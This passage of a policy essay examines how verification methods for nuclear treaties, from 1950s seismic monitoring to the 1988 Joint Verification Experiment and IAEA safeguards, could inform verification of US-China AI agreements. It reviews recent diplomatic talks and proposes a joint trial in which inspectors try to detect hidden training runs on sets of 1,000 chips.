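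Force is the remaining option, and Iran is a discouraging precedent. The strikes on Iran wrecked its enrichment plants, but they left the uranium unaccounted for, and most inspectors ended up outside the country. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips but not any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

The 2015 Iran deal dealt with the veto more cleverly. Any of the major participants could complain of a serious violation, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned in late September, but the mechanism did not bring the inspectors back. Iran, Russia and China rejected its legal basis, and the dispute was still going on a year later,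 according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

An AI agreement could apply the same principle to a pause. If a government refused an inspection, as North Korea did in 1993, or failed to explain a discrepancy within a few days, it would have to halt the suspected run until a majority of the governing board voted to let it continue, so it would no longer gain from delay. A false alarm would be affordable. Keeping 29,000 chips idle for 30 days would waste about 21 million chip-hours, or $42 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and the agreement could promise to compensate an operator that turned out to be innocent. Satellites could help check that the building had cooled down. A government that kept the chips running anyway would reveal its intentions within days, leaving the others most of the run's 100 days to decide whether to cut supplies, impose sanctions or resume their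 own work.

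## Testing methods before a treaty exists

A shutdown within days would need instruments that both governments trusted before the alarm, because a government under suspicion has a strong reason to dispute them afterwards. Nuclear rivals often tested verification methods early, in one case 20 years before they signed any agreement.

### Twenty years of practice for a test ban

The first attempt to agree on methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban was too hasty. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight Western and communist countries met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 posts on land and ten on ships could monitor a ban on explosions as small as a few kilotons. They had data from only one underground explosion, an American test. New American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected, and in January 1959 the United States told the Soviet Union that many more earthquakes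 would look like explosions than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators resisted reopening the question, and the talks slowed.

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts. Seismologists from NATO, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries took part. Their job was only to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. They could not negotiate a treaty or rule on whether a particular tremor was caused by a bomb. This narrow task probably helped the group survive when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union broke off their own test-ban talks in 1980.

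In 1978 the group proposed a network of about 50 stations that would send their data over the lines weather services already used. It then tested the idea three times.

| Trial | Participants | What they exchanged | What they changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months in 1984 | 37 countries | Brief summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength | Added full recordings, because summaries left too much uncertain |
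| Six weeks in 1991 | 34 countries | Full recordings, analysed at centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | Replaced the four centres with one |
| From January 1995 | Dozens of countries | Continuous data from the main stations, sent to one centre near Washington | Passed the system on to the treaty organisation in Vienna |

Formal negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban began in January 1994 and ended in September 1996. The treaty's seismic network has 50 main stations, about the number the group had suggested in 1978, and 120 auxiliary ones. Seismologists had already found that four data centres were too many, so diplomats did not have to learn this after signing the treaty.

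Negotiators designed the treaty's other three sensor networks during the talks, without comparable trials, so testing methods beforehand was not strictly necessary for a deal. It was also not enough to bring the treaty into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and some senators still argued that nobody could verify it.

### Two explosions in 1988

The trial with the clearest political effect concerned two treaties, signed in 1974 and 1976, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear explosions below 150 kilotons. The US Senate had not approved either treaty, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

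Much of that suspicion came from geology. The rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb registers about 0.35 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. In the formula for hard rock, magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in power. An analyst who judged a Soviet test by Nevada's standards would therefore overestimate it by:

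10^(0.35 / 0.75) ≈ 2.9

A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons. American officials corrected for part of the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. The best way to settle the argument was to measure a Soviet explosion from close by.

Private scientists tried joint seismic monitoring before their governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismographs near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the American side. The Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons at the time, and after it resumed in 1987 the Americans had to switch the instruments off during explosions. They still learned how waves travelled through the local rock, and Soviet officials learned that they could host American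 instruments without serious harm.

The American and Soviet governments agreed on their own Joint Verification Experiment in December 1987. Specialists from the two countries toured each other's test sites in January 1988. On 17 August a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk.

The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses recorded how fast it shortened. A more powerful bomb drives a faster shock wave, so scientists could calculate the bomb's power from that speed. Soviet scientists had a similar technique. Both countries also recorded the explosions on distant seismographs and could now check those readings against a measurement taken close to the bomb. The public record gives the power of each explosion only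 as between 100 and 150 kilotons.

Negotiators then wrote new verification rules for both treaties. For explosions planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock on site. The host could fit equipment to block signals that might reveal how the weapon worked. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the rules in June 1990, and the US Senate approved the treaties 98 to 0 in September. Both treaties took effect on 11 December, more than 16 years after the first was signed.

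By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so American teams never used their new right to measure a Soviet explosion.

The experiment is hard to separate from the improvement in US-Soviet relations that made it possible. Gorbachev's willingness to admit Americans was a political change, as it was in the INF talks. Some critics also thought the Reagan administration insisted on the cable method to delay stricter limits, since calibrated seismographs would have been nearly as good. But the senators' stated objection had been about measurement, and the experiment addressed it.

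The same private group went further in July 1989, when the Soviet navy let American scientists hold a radiation detector over a nuclear cruise missile on the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The detector confirmed that the missile carried a warhead. It also recorded details of the warhead's materials, which information barriers were later designed to hide.

### How safeguards grew

Baker argues that all the strongest nuclear verification systems came after weaker ones, and recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that governments can expand. People would learn from low-stakes inspections that the disadvantages are bearable. His two examples are the IAEA and the missile treaties, under which inspectors visited intermediate-range missile sites before the more sensitive long-range ones.

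| Year | What the IAEA's rules covered |
|---|---|
| 1957 | The agency gained the authority to inspect but had no system for doing so |
| 1961 | Research reactors and other small reactors |
| 1964 | Large reactors |
| 1965–68 | Reprocessing plants and fuel factories as well |
| 1971 | All nuclear material in a state without nuclear weapons |
| 1997 | Undeclared activity, in states that accept the Additional Protocol |

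The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards started small in 1959, with three tonnes of Canadian uranium bound for Japan. The Soviet Union opposed the system until about 1963, then helped to extend it. In 1964 the United States voluntarily opened Yankee, a commercial power station in Massachusetts, to the agency's inspectors. The inspectors gained practice on a large reactor, and other countries saw that a superpower would accept inspections.

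These dates support Baker's account of the order of events but not of their speed. The rules expanded from covering small reactors to covering whole countries in ten years. Extending them to undeclared activity took another 26 years, and governments acted only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. An AI agreement that took as long, or that needed a similar shock, would be of little use.

His rule also looks stronger because it starts from the successes. Even if every strong system had a weak predecessor, many weak systems may never have led to a strong one. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has gone more than 50 years without inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, started with a strong system and had no weaker inspectorate before it. Instead, many governments practised by holding trial inspections at their own chemical plants from the late 1980s.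 In 1989, more than three years before the convention opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and visit each other's sites.

A weak first system can also do harm. While the agency was inspecting the declared parts of Tuwaitha, its clean reports gave other governments some reason not to worry about the rest. Early rules can be hard to remove. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so countries that prefer the 1971 terms, such as Brazil and Egypt, can keep them. In 1974 the agency began exempting countries with very little nuclear material from most routine checks. Saudi Arabia used this exemption until the end of 2024, when it was already building its first research reactor.

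The same could happen with AI. If a first agreement covered only the main training run above 10^26 FLOP, developers could shift more work to the later practice stage, and companies that had built their data centres around the rule would lobby to keep it. Baker therefore wants the first system to have flexible powers, so that governments can close its gaps once they are willing. An experiment carries less of this risk than a permanent inspectorate because it ends on an agreed date and gives nobody a legal right to its rules.

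### Politics or technology

Panda and McKeon recommended more of this preparation in September 2026. They want specialists to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and they propose an expert verification exchange. They think people who work on AI verification and people who have worked on nuclear weapons need to talk more, because even excellent engineering has to become a diplomatic agreement and then a lasting institution. They also warn against planning for the worst case and insist on settling definitions, however tedious.

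They think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, both within and between states, and expect the same with AI. On its podcast, the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, instead attributes 60 years of nuclear agreements largely to technology, because rivals could not trust each other's promises until they had tools to check them. It concludes that the world urgently needs such tools for AI.

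The cases offer some support to each side. SALT I had to wait for satellites, but the seismologists had a workable plan in 1978 and waited 16 years for negotiations to begin. The 1988 experiment addressed a real measurement problem, but it became possible only once leaders wanted it. The seismologists' experience suggests that early technical work is worthwhile even if Panda and McKeon are right, because political openings can be short. The test-ban talks of the 1990s lasted less than three years. Baker, Harack and their colleagues expect AI verification to need years of engineering that has barely begun, so an opening in 2027 would probably come too soon.

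Some experts are still preparing for nuclear talks, although none are scheduled. UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) announces that an expert panel on nuclear disarmament verification will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December, ten months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about checking each other. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new AI safety talks. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may have helped win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says.

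An unofficial group of American and Chinese security experts proposed more specific ideas in September. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A participant from Fudan University, identified only as Jiang, proposed a military hotline and a ban on AI attacks against nuclear command networks, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy.

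China's commerce ministry confirmed that Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue that month as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped it would lead to protocols on runaway AI agents and on criminals or other non-state groups (Now Finance, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

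Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it artificial intelligence.

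Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An inspectorate would conflict with this limit, but a joint experiment might not, since it would create no international authority.

In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would follow a warning.

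Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Describing their understanding on military AI, Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. The second wording is narrower and could leave out most of what armed forces do with AI, from choosing a single target to scheduling repairs. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

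A channel set up to report AI incidents may later serve other purposes. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up communication centres in their capitals to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The centres soon carried the notifications that the INF Treaty required, and later those for START I. The AI channel could likewise carry declarations of training runs, if the countries using it ever agreed to make them.

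### Cooperation among other governments

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise research on AI's capabilities and risks, but they have no power to inspect anything, and military AI is outside their mandate. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026.

Government AI safety institutes come closer to what the seismologists did. Ten of them, from the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and elsewhere, formed a network in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. Unlike the 1984 seismic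 trial, these exercises did not bring rivals together, since China does not belong to the network.

| Initiative | What participants do | Does it include verification? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Discuss risks and possibly testing methods | No |
| US-China incident channel | Warn each other of serious incidents | No, the recipient has to take the sender's word |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Keep humans involved in military decisions | No |
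| UN scientific panel | Summarises research | No |
| Network of safety institutes | Test the same models and compare methods | No, but it is useful practice for testing models |
| Amodo's pilot and Lucid Computing's testbed | Try out and attack ways of monitoring chips | Yes, but not between rival governments |

### A first AI trial

An American-Chinese test modeled on the 1988 experiment would start with something both sides could measure without learning each other's secrets. Each country could set aside 1,000 AI chips and use them to train a small model on public data. The Chinese site could use Huawei chips and the American site Nvidia chips, because a treaty would have to cover both.

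The teams could then test whether visitors can detect undeclared work. Over ten days, each host would run 20 sessions of 12 hours and declare its work in each. Before every session, it would toss a coin to decide whether to hide a second training job among the declared work. The visitors would have to say which sessions contained a hidden job. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more sessions right only about 2% of the time, so 15 correct answers would be a reasonable pass mark.

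The trial would use 240,000 chip-hours at each site, worth $480,000 at $2 an hour. Even if the visitors raised no false alarms in ten honest sessions, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 26%, far too high for a system that monitored hundreds of data centres every day. The teams would have to repeat the trial many times, which is feasible because the trial is cheap.

Both sides would also have to agree on instruments, such as power sensors, network taps and a trusted computer for repeating parts of the training. They could build identical sets together and choose at random which to use, as with an information barrier. Each side should also bring its own methods. In 1988, measuring nuclear explosions at close range was valuable partly because it calibrated distant seismographs. Similarly, an infrared satellite could image a data centre while meters inside recorded its exact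 power use, helping analysts improve their estimates from satellite images.

Access may be the hardest part to arrange. In November, American officials tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Sensors or trusted servers for a Chinese site might also need export licences. Who would take charge in Washington is unclear too. The News International reports that China handles AI partly through its arms-control bureaucracy, while American responsibility is spread over the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. In 1988 the American weapons laboratories already had the instruments and people who knew how to use them.

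The 1988 teams could keep their exact figures private because only two governments had to be convinced. An AI agreement would eventually need other countries to supply chips, impose sanctions or believe an accusation, so teams testing methods for AI should publish their scores, including the hidden computing jobs they missed. The two governments could keep the details of a successful deception to themselves until engineers had found a defence.

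If neither government wanted to host a trial, universities could start with a few racks of chips, as Cochran's seismologists started with a few instruments in Kazakhstan. They would still need permission from both governments, and they might have to accept, as Cochran did, that the host country would switch off the instruments during activities it wanted to keep secret.
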